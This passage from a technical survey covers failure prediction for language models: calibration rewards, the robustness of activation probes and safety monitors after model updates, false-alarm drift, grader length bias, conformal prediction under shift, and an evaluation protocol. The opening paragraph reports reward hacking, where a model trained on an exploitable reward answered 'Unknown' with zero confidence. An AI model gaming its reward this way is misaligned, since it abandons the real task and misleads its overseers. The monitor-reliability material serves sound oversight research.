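With k = 2, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts. In some runs with exploitable rewards, it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Training with k = 2 brought accuracy down to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but did almost no harm on BigMath, another mathematics set, even on questions that the model got right only a third of the time. A model doesn't always find the exploit, so one successful training run is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

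The safe reward also improved calibration. On BigMath, the model trained with k = 1 was well calibrated, while the one trained only for correctness was overconfident. A correctness-only reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't correct a model that starts out overconfident.

Even a reward that the theory classes as safe can fail in practice. One such reward, which penalises overconfidence especially heavily, reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33%, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded. The theory describes which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. The theory also assumes that the grading is correct. If a grader rejects the correct answer "Halle an der Saale", the reward trains the model to be less confident in it.

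## Does a score keep its meaning when the model or its setting changes?

After a model update, a score often still ranks failures above successes, but its probabilities no longer match actual failure rates or its alarm threshold needs resetting. The ranking is less likely to hold after fine-tuning or in a new language. These changes can happen even if no one trains the model to raise the score.

Suppose a score estimates each answer's probability of being wrong, and an operator reviews every answer above 0.5. The table shows five answers, two of them wrong, before a change and after three different changes:

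| Situation | Wrong answers | Right answers | AUROC | Average score | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 1 | 40% | Both wrong answers |
| Ranking degrades | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.67 | 40% | One wrong, one right |
| Probabilities are off | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.36 | 1 | 62% | Both wrong answers |
| Threshold no longer fits | 0.48, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.35, 0.30 | 1 | 40% | None |

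The true failure rate is 40% in every row. Recalibration would correct the 62%, and a threshold of 0.43 would make the last row work again, but neither change would fix a degraded ranking.

### Calibration after post-training

Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions were well calibrated before post-training and clearly less well calibrated afterwards.

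Post-training doesn't harm every confidence score. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they came from. In five of the six, the confidence that the models stated in words ranked answers better after reasoning training. Calibration could still have worsened, because ranking doesn't measure it. The evidence on calibration is mixed. Devic and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than their predecessors, while Althoubi cites one in which reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned longer.

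Calibration also gets worse when an operator moves a fitted score to another model family. Althoubi combined six signals in a formula fitted on one family and applied it to another. In five of six moves, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86. But the formula fitted on Gemma 3 had an expected calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for the formula fitted on Olmo 3 itself. Individual signals can also change direction, as log-probability did in one model when reasoning was switched on.

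### Reusing a probe after an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, updated the models and applied the old probes unchanged. Some updates were *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others were LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run:

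| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the updated models usually still encoded the information, but in a different direction. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same texts through both versions of a model and fitting a map between their activations. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair.

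Results in Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, look much more favourable. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's output. The AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and Duan's probe for that set was also the most stable of the four. It lost at least 0.05 in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the privacy probe. Duan's figures also include six layers, while Tsatsos selected a layer that worked well.

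Other tests suggest that a probe's accuracy on a changed model depends on the layer and the amount of further training. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), probes trained on Qwen2.5 7B lost accuracy in most layers of its chat version but stayed accurate in several later layers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the performance of probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps.

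Most of these probes detect properties of the prompt. Updating a model doesn't change whether a request is harmful, but it does change which questions the model gets right, so probes that predict errors may perform worse. Alpman and Altun (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. They moved probes between six models from four families, using a rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. For safety and task properties of the prompt, the moved probes kept 94 to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the new model.

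They also tried to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with a user. A logistic-regression probe trained on the new model scored 0.82, while one moved from the old model scored 0.62. A simpler probe, the difference between average activations when the model gave in and when it didn't, fell from 0.78 to 0.71 when moved. The models often disagreed about when to give in, so even a probe that transferred perfectly would have predicted the old model's behaviour rather than the new one's. The test covered only 32 claims, but a correctness probe has the same problem whenever an update fixes some errors and introduces others.

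The token position a probe reads may matter too. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training. Probes trained before post-training still worked afterward on activations from the text itself. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse than probes had before post-training in four of six model families, on at least one collection of texts. Many correctness probes use activations near that position.

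Smaller changes in how a model runs are mostly harmless. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied numerical precision and the number of requests processed together. The accuracy of probes on the end of the prompt never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. But rounding differences can change which token the model outputs. With one common 16-bit format, changing the number of requests made the outputs diverge by the twentieth token in a quarter of cases. Where the texts had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with under 0.2% where they matched. A changed verdict on a diverged text isn't necessarily a mistake, because the probe was judging a different text.

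### False alarms with an unchanged ranking

An operator who checks only the AUROC after a model update can miss a large rise in false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful requests flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model. In the worst of 18 tests, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUROC in any test changed by more than 0.0058.

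A uniform shift in scores can produce such a jump. If harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If the update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags 15%. Harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking of prompts doesn't change.

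The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first part of the study. In the second part, it doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one. The parts differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so the study can't show which of these caused the different results.

Shire and Kim could detect most of these changes without new labels by estimating the false-alarm rate from the average and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts. This method flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. It wrongly flagged 10% of the other cases. In the first part of the study, using harmless prompts to reset the threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

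Resetting the threshold is harder for a probe that predicts errors, because it requires right answers instead of harmless prompts. A stored harmless prompt is still harmless after the update, but the new model may answer a stored question differently, so the operator has to grade the new answers before using them. Grading takes little work if the stored questions have reference answers and an automatic check is reliable.

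A threshold set on one dataset can work poorly on another, even if the model stays the same. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one dataset and applied it to XSTest's safe prompts. False alarms rose to 27% for probes trained on the model itself and to 31% for probes moved from another model. In Tsatsos's tests, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection.

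### New languages and answer formats

A change of language can damage the ranking as well. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked four models factual questions in five languages. They trained a small network on the models' attention values to predict wrong answers. These are rounded averages for questions about capitals, with AUROCs for three kinds of training data:

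| Language of the questions | Model's accuracy | Same language | English only | All five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The models' activations still contained usable information about errors in Urdu, but a detector trained on English could hardly use it. Adding the other languages to the training data made up nearly all of the difference. Part of the remaining gap to English may come from grading, because the automatic check agreed with people on over 95% of English answers but only about 88% of the others. If the extra grading mistakes were random, they would lower an AUROC of 0.80 by about 0.04.

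The failure rate rose from 23% in English to 74% in Urdu. Probabilities calibrated on English answers would therefore greatly understate the risk of failure in Urdu, even if the score had ranked Urdu answers as well as English ones.

The format of the answer also matters. In Althoubi's study, the AUROC of entropy at the answer token ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks for a single model. Althoubi also reports that majority-vote accuracy fell from 50% to 29% in Ding's experiment with shuffled answer options.

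### Length as a hidden driver

Many scores depend partly on the length of the answer. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that averaging over tokens doesn't remove this dependence. With Llama 3.1 8B, sequence probability made longer outputs look riskier, while perplexity and average token entropy made them look safer. One possible reason is that later tokens are easier to predict because more text precedes them.

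In translation, quality was almost unrelated to length, so the trend in the scores was misleading. Vashurin and colleagues remove it by fitting a straight line that predicts the score u from the number of tokens n, then subtracting the prediction:

u_corrected = u − (αn + β)

Suppose the fitted line for average entropy is 0.50 − 0.002n, where n is the translation's length in tokens. A 50-token translation with an entropy of 0.45 and a 150-token translation with an entropy of 0.25 are both 0.05 above the line. So their corrected scores are equal, even though the raw scores make the short translation look much riskier.

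An answer's length sometimes indicates its quality. In school mathematics, longer solutions were more often wrong, and in news summaries, longer outputs were slightly better. For these tasks, the researchers estimate the relation between length and quality from graded answers and add it back to the score. They report better ranking across translation, summarisation and mathematics. But each fitted line describes one model on one task, so it could become inaccurate if an update makes the model's answers longer.

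Reasoning length can serve as a confidence score. Devic and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with correct answers. Length separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well as stated confidence, with an AUROC within two or three points on a 100-point scale. Adding the two scores did best in 110 of 120 comparisons. Length was of little use in the models before reasoning training, so the researchers concluded that this training creates the signal.

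Althoubi's results suggest that the type of question matters more than whether the model uses reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, response length had an average AUROC of 0.87 for models with reasoning and 0.88 for those without. On multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Hard mathematics problems take more writing, whereas multiple-choice answers vary less in length. In every model, the AUROC for length was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500.

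Scores that seem to measure doubt may depend on length too. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted errors for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the part that length explained. *U-Space* (2026) reports that median reasoning length on four benchmarks was 1.3 to 4.8 times as great for wrong answers as for right ones, though the lengths overlapped considerably. Training a model to reason more briefly could therefore change what all these scores mean.

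### When the grader has the same bias

A grader that penalises long answers can make length look like a good error detector. ROUGE-L F1, a common automatic measure, compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. If the reference is "Halle", the answer "Halle" scores 1, but "Handel was born in Halle" scores 0.33 because four of its five words aren't in the reference. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the grader marks the longer answer wrong even though it is correct.

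| Answer | Words (risk score) | Actually | ROUGE-L F1 | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halle | 1 | Right | 1 | Right |
| Leipzig | 1 | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |
| Handel was born in Halle | 5 | Right | 0.33 | Wrong |
| Handel was born in Leipzig | 5 | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |

The number of words has an AUROC of 0.5 under the true labels and 0.83 under the grader's labels, although it contains no information about Handel's birthplace. The grader's labels similarly raise the AUROC of any score that increases with length, such as negative sequence probability.

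*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* found this effect in real evaluations. Answer length was competitive with uncertainty scores when graders relied on word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. Exact matching of final numbers or option letters usually avoids the problem, which makes Althoubi's results on length more credible.

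### What regular regrading can detect

An operator can check for all three kinds of loss by periodically grading a fresh random sample of answers. Shifted thresholds are the easiest to detect. In a sample of 200 answers with 20 wrong, a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 15% would increase the number of correct answers flagged from about two to 27. But with only 20 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so a fall to 0.70 could be due to chance. Halving that margin would require grading roughly four times as many answers.

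The sample must include answers with low risk scores, because people who grade only flagged answers will find false alarms but never the errors that the score missed. A random sample can also miss problems in small groups of users. If 2% of questions are in Urdu, a random sample of 200 will contain about four of them, too few to show that the score has stopped working for Urdu. Sampling each language separately solves this problem for languages, but operators can sample other groups this way only if they have thought to separate them.

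Regrading can't reveal a failure that began after the latest sample, and it repeats any bias in the grader. For example, an operator who regrades with ROUGE-L every month will keep finding that long answers are risky. If an operator replaces the model that judges the answers, the measured error rate may change even when the answers haven't. Having both judges grade the same set of earlier answers would separate the effect of the new judge from a change in the answers.

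## How can failure prediction be improved and tested?

Combining scores often improves failure prediction, and a second model can catch some of the errors that the first model makes repeatedly. Statistical methods can guarantee a limit on the error rate, but only for data like those used to set them up. All these methods can fail on new data, so an operator has to test a score on the kinds of tasks and failures that will occur in use.

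### Falling back on sequence probability

In ProbeDrift, trained probes did well on familiar short answers and usually lost to sequence probability on unfamiliar ones. Stacey and colleagues therefore designed Hybrid Back-Off, which relies less on the probe as an answer's activations get further from the training data:

1. Rank the answer's Mahalanobis distance among those of the N training examples, and divide the rank by N + 1. The result, R, is near 0 for the most familiar answers and near 1 for the least familiar.
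2. Give sequence probability a weight of R + 0.5, or 1 if R is above 0.5. The probe gets the rest.
3. Convert both risk scores to ranks within the test set, so that they share a scale, and take the weighted average.

Suppose an answer has an R of 0.2 and risk ranks of 0.9 on the probe and 0.4 on sequence probability. The probe has a weight of 0.3 and sequence probability has a weight of 0.7, so the combined risk is 0.55. If R were 0.6, the probe would have no weight and the combined risk would be 0.4.

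For Llama 3.1 8B on short answers, Hybrid Back-Off had a PRR of 0.66 in distribution and 0.61 under the mildest shift, better than either component alone. Under the three larger shifts it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, so its only benefit there came from switching the probe off. For Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.61 under the mildest shift, slightly below sequence probability at 0.64.

The method fails on long answers, where sequence probability is no better than chance. Even on in-distribution data, it lowered PRR from 0.32 for the probe alone to 0.20 for Llama, and from 0.32 to 0.03 for Gemma. Much of this loss comes from the weighting rule, which gives the probe no weight when an answer is further from the training data than the median training example. This probably rules out the probe for at least half of in-distribution answers. The third step also requires the whole test set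 at once. A live system could rank each answer against stored earlier answers, but those ranks would shift if the scores drifted.

### Getting below the risk floor

Semantic entropy gives the same score, zero, to every answer on which all samples agree. Suppose 60% of a model's answers have zero entropy and 20% of those are wrong. Even the strictest threshold accepts all of them, and so has a 20% error rate among accepted answers. An operator who wants an error rate of at most 5% can't get it by tightening the threshold.

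Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, lowered this floor by adding a probe. Their probe reads the model's activations on the question and estimates p, the probability that the answer will be right. A logistic regression then combines 1 − p with an entropy-based score u:

risk = σ(a·u + b·(1 − p) + c)

Training on labelled answers sets a, b and c. The two inputs, semantic entropy and the probe's score, contain different information. Their rank correlation on TriviaQA was only 0.34 to 0.54 in four small models. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81), while the probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84).

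With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, scores that combined entropy with the probe could bring the error rate down to 15% without rejecting nearly every answer, but no entropy-based score could do this alone. Averaged over the four models, the combination improved AUROC on all three datasets, and it usually brought the actual error rate closer to the operator's target. The exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably bring the error rate closer to the target.

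These results cover only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Like the probe, the combined score needs labels, so an operator will probably have to refit it when the task changes.

### Reading the answer with a second model

A probe on the model that gave the answer has trouble with self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model, the verifier, read the question and the first model's answer, and trained another probe on the verifier's activations. The final score is a weighted average:

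score = (1 − λ)·s_own + λ·s_verifier

The researchers chose the weight λ on validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When they trained the probes on TriviaQA instead, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83, which is still higher than the 0.79 from training on SciQ without the second model. Across four models and two datasets, the gain was 0.01 to 0.08 in distribution and 0.05 to 0.10 out of distribution.

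The method works because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Some of that difference must come from size, since a much larger model knows more answers.

This is no longer pure self-monitoring. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, which gives the smaller model's own activations no weight. A smaller verifier can also help. Llama 3.2 3B raised the AUROC on the same errors from 0.825 to 0.845, while Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. Reading a finished answer takes much less computation than writing one, so a large model can be practical as a verifier even when using it to write the answers would take too much computation.

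### Teaching a model to state what its probe detects

Users who get only text from a model can't run a probe on it. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tried to put the probe's information into the text. They worked mainly with Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model whose stated confidence was far too high. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.54 on three other sets of factual questions.

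The researchers first trained a linear probe at the point between the reasoning and the answer. They then sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's estimate. For example, if the probe gave 0.66, "I'm around 85% sure" became "I'm around 66% sure". A second model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, and the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on the rest. This trains the model to copy a fixed number, so unlike a reward for high confidence, it gives the model no incentive to raise its confidence.

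The trained model's ECE was 0.02 on TriviaQA and 0.11 on the other three datasets. Recalibrating the original model's stated confidence on TriviaQA matched this result on TriviaQA but left an ECE of 0.27 on the others. Using the average probe score for each question as the label, instead of a separate score for each response, reduced the trained model's ECE on the other datasets from 0.11 to 0.10.

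Training a model on the share of a question's sampled answers that were right worked less well than training it on the probe's estimates, even though that share is a better estimate of the model's true accuracy. Training on the share gave an ECE of 0.23 on the other datasets. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's estimate because the information is in its activations, but has to memorise the rest of the variation in accuracy question by question. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

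The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as a majority vote. On MATH-500, the probe trained on TriviaQA still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but its ECE was 0.40. Since the model got 94% of those answers right, the probe's probabilities must have been mostly far too low. The fine-tuned model ranked its answers equally well and had an ECE of 0.05. That low ECE is weak evidence, because the fine-tuned model was right 90% of the time and could have done about as well by always stating 95% confidence.

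Consistent errors also remained. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on multiple-choice questions, asking each one with the options in four different orders. Where the original model's most common answer was the same wrong one in every order, only 4% of its answers were right, but the probe gave them an average probability of 0.67. The fine-tuned model gave its own consistent errors an average of 0.69. Both gave consistently right answers an average of 0.91, so the scores may still help rank right answers above consistent errors. But a user who accepts every answer scored above 0.5 would accept most of these errors.

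### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which SAFE uses to limit a robot monitor's false alarms, can also turn any score into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

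1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and collect n labelled calibration questions that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each question, compute how badly the right answer fits the model's output, for instance as one minus the probability the model gives it.
3. Sort these scores from low to high. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate answer with a score of at most q.

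Suppose α is 0.2 and nine calibration questions have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. The threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. If the model then gives "Leipzig" a probability of 0.55, "Halle" 0.41 and "London" 0.04, their scores are 0.45, 0.59 and 0.96. The set contains "Leipzig" and "Halle", so it includes the right answer.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration and new questions would not change the probability of the data. If this holds and all ten scores are sorted, the score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions. It is among the lowest eight 80% of the time, and then it can't exceed q. This argument holds even if the model is bad. A random score would also give sets that contain the correct answer 80% of the time, but they would be too large to be useful.

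The 80% is an average over all questions, so it could be 95% for easy ones and much lower for hard ones. Confident errors can also make up most of the misses. If the model gave "Leipzig" 0.90 and "Halle" 0.05, the set would contain only "Leipzig", and a user might take the small set as a sign of certainty.

### What a shift does to the guarantee

Changing the settings can break the guarantee even if the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only temperature and quantisation. They ran eight small models on MMLU-Pro in a 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5, aiming for prediction sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The sets contained it 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used one of eleven other settings, the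 average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% with the worst setting for each model.

In the Handel example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "Leipzig" from 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers that of "Halle" from 0.41 to 0.36. The score for "Halle" is then 0.64, above the old threshold of 0.60, so the set no longer includes the right answer. Nine of the eleven mismatched settings had a higher temperature than the one in use, so the 63.9% mainly reflects large changes in temperature. The loss also depended on the dataset and was much smaller on commonsense questions, where the average was 82.7%.

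If an operator knows which settings might occur, calibrating under each and using the highest threshold restores the guarantee, at the price of larger sets. New kinds of question are harder to prepare for. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a limit on the damage for a version that weights the calibration examples:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w_i d_i

Here coverage is the chance that the set contains the right answer, and w_i is the weight of calibration example i. The distance d_i measures how much swapping example i with the new example changes the distribution of the whole dataset. It is 0 for exchangeable data and at most 1. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests giving recent examples more weight, which helps if the data change gradually. But the distances depend on the right answers as well as the questions, so an operator can't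 calculate them from unlabelled data.

Another option is to use the model's own predictions as labels for the new data. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) found that a version of this reduced the loss of coverage on three datasets of small images but made the prediction sets larger. Their theory assumes a limit on how far the inputs in each class can shift.

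A better score can also reduce the effect of a shift, though it doesn't restore the guarantee. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) built such a score from activations at every layer. They convert each layer's activations to token probabilities and measure how much more probable the answer becomes when the model sees the question. They add up these gains over the layers, rescale the total among the sampled answers, and average it with the share of samples that gave that answer.

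Wang and colleagues then calibrated on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another. Averaged over five models, 11.9% of their method's answer sets lacked the right answer, compared with 14.4% for an earlier conformal method. Their sets were also smaller, averaging 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. They don't claim that their method is valid when the test data differ from the calibration data, and the miss rate on any particular new subject could be higher than the average.

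Their sets can contain only answers that the model has sampled. If every sample is "Leipzig" but the correct answer is "Halle", no threshold can add "Halle" to the set. The calibration step counts such questions as misses at any finite threshold, so if they make up 15% of the data, the method can't offer a meaningful 10% miss rate. Self-consistent errors therefore limit how low the miss rate can go here too.

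### When failures are rare

Suppose 2% of 10,000 tasks fail, and a monitor catches 80% of the failures while wrongly flagging 20% of the successes. It raises 160 true alarms and 1,960 false ones, so only 7.5% of the 2,120 alarms are correct. It misses the other 40 failures.

In general, if d is the share of failures the monitor catches, a the share of successes it flags and f the failure rate,

share of alarms that are correct = d·f / [d·f + a·(1 − f)]

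At a failure rate of 20%, half of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms on a hard benchmark can therefore greatly overestimate the share on everyday tasks.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed failures. If the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.88. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave 98 false alarms, but the monitor would catch only about 52 of the 200 failures.

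Whether 2,120 reviews are worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does compared with the effort of a review. If reviewers catch every failure in the tasks they review, using the monitor prevents 160 failures with 2,120 reviews, so it is better than reviewing nothing if preventing a failure is worth more than about 13 reviews. Reviewing all 10,000 tasks would prevent the remaining 40 failures with another 7,880 reviews, which is worthwhile if preventing a failure is worth more than 197 reviews. Between those two values, using the monitor is the best of the three options, even though more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

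### A test protocol

No single number can cover all the ways a score can fail. The following steps test for the main ones.

1. Fix everything before the test. This includes the score's formula, its threshold and the external check for failure. Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend reporting temperature and quantisation with the same care as the dataset and the model.

2. Increase the shift in stages. Start with new questions from the dataset used for fitting, then move to another dataset for the same task, then to a different task, with both short and long answers. Test a model update separately, since changing everything at once hides the cause of a failure. Stacey and colleagues also ask researchers to reuse one another's test sets and to publish negative results. Their reduced test, with three datasets and three degrees of shift, gave PRRs that differed from those of the full version by at most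 0.09 on average.

3. Include simple baselines. One should need no training, such as sequence probability. A plain probe on the middle layer and a baseline that uses only answer length or step count are also worth including. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable results but did not reliably help. Collecting the samples or activations often took most of the computing time, so a comparison should report cost as well.

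4. Separate the types of error. Draw extra samples for each wrong answer and report results for self-consistent and varying errors separately, along with how common each type is. Compare both with the same set of right answers. Use different samples for sorting the errors and for computing the score, and sample at the temperature used in practice.

5. Rank answers to the same problem. Collect several answers per problem and compute AUROC only from pairs that share a problem, so that difficulty can't account for the result.

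6. Apply the fixed threshold and count the consequences. Report how many tasks the system accepts, how many of those fail, and what share of alarms are correct at the failure rate expected in use. Phillips and colleagues set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% and measure how far the actual rate is from each target, which exposes poor control that an AUROC can hide. Then compare the total cost with that of the best baseline, and with reviewing everything or nothing.

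The last step needs a lot of grading when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 2%, finding 100 failures in a random sample takes about 5,000 graded tasks. An evaluator can save work by grading every alarm but only a random tenth of the other tasks, and counting each failure found in that tenth as ten. In the example above, this would mean grading 2,120 alarms and 788 other tasks. Those 788 tasks should contain about four failures, which gives the right estimate of 40 missed failures. But they could easily contain two or seven, and the estimate would then be 20 or 70.
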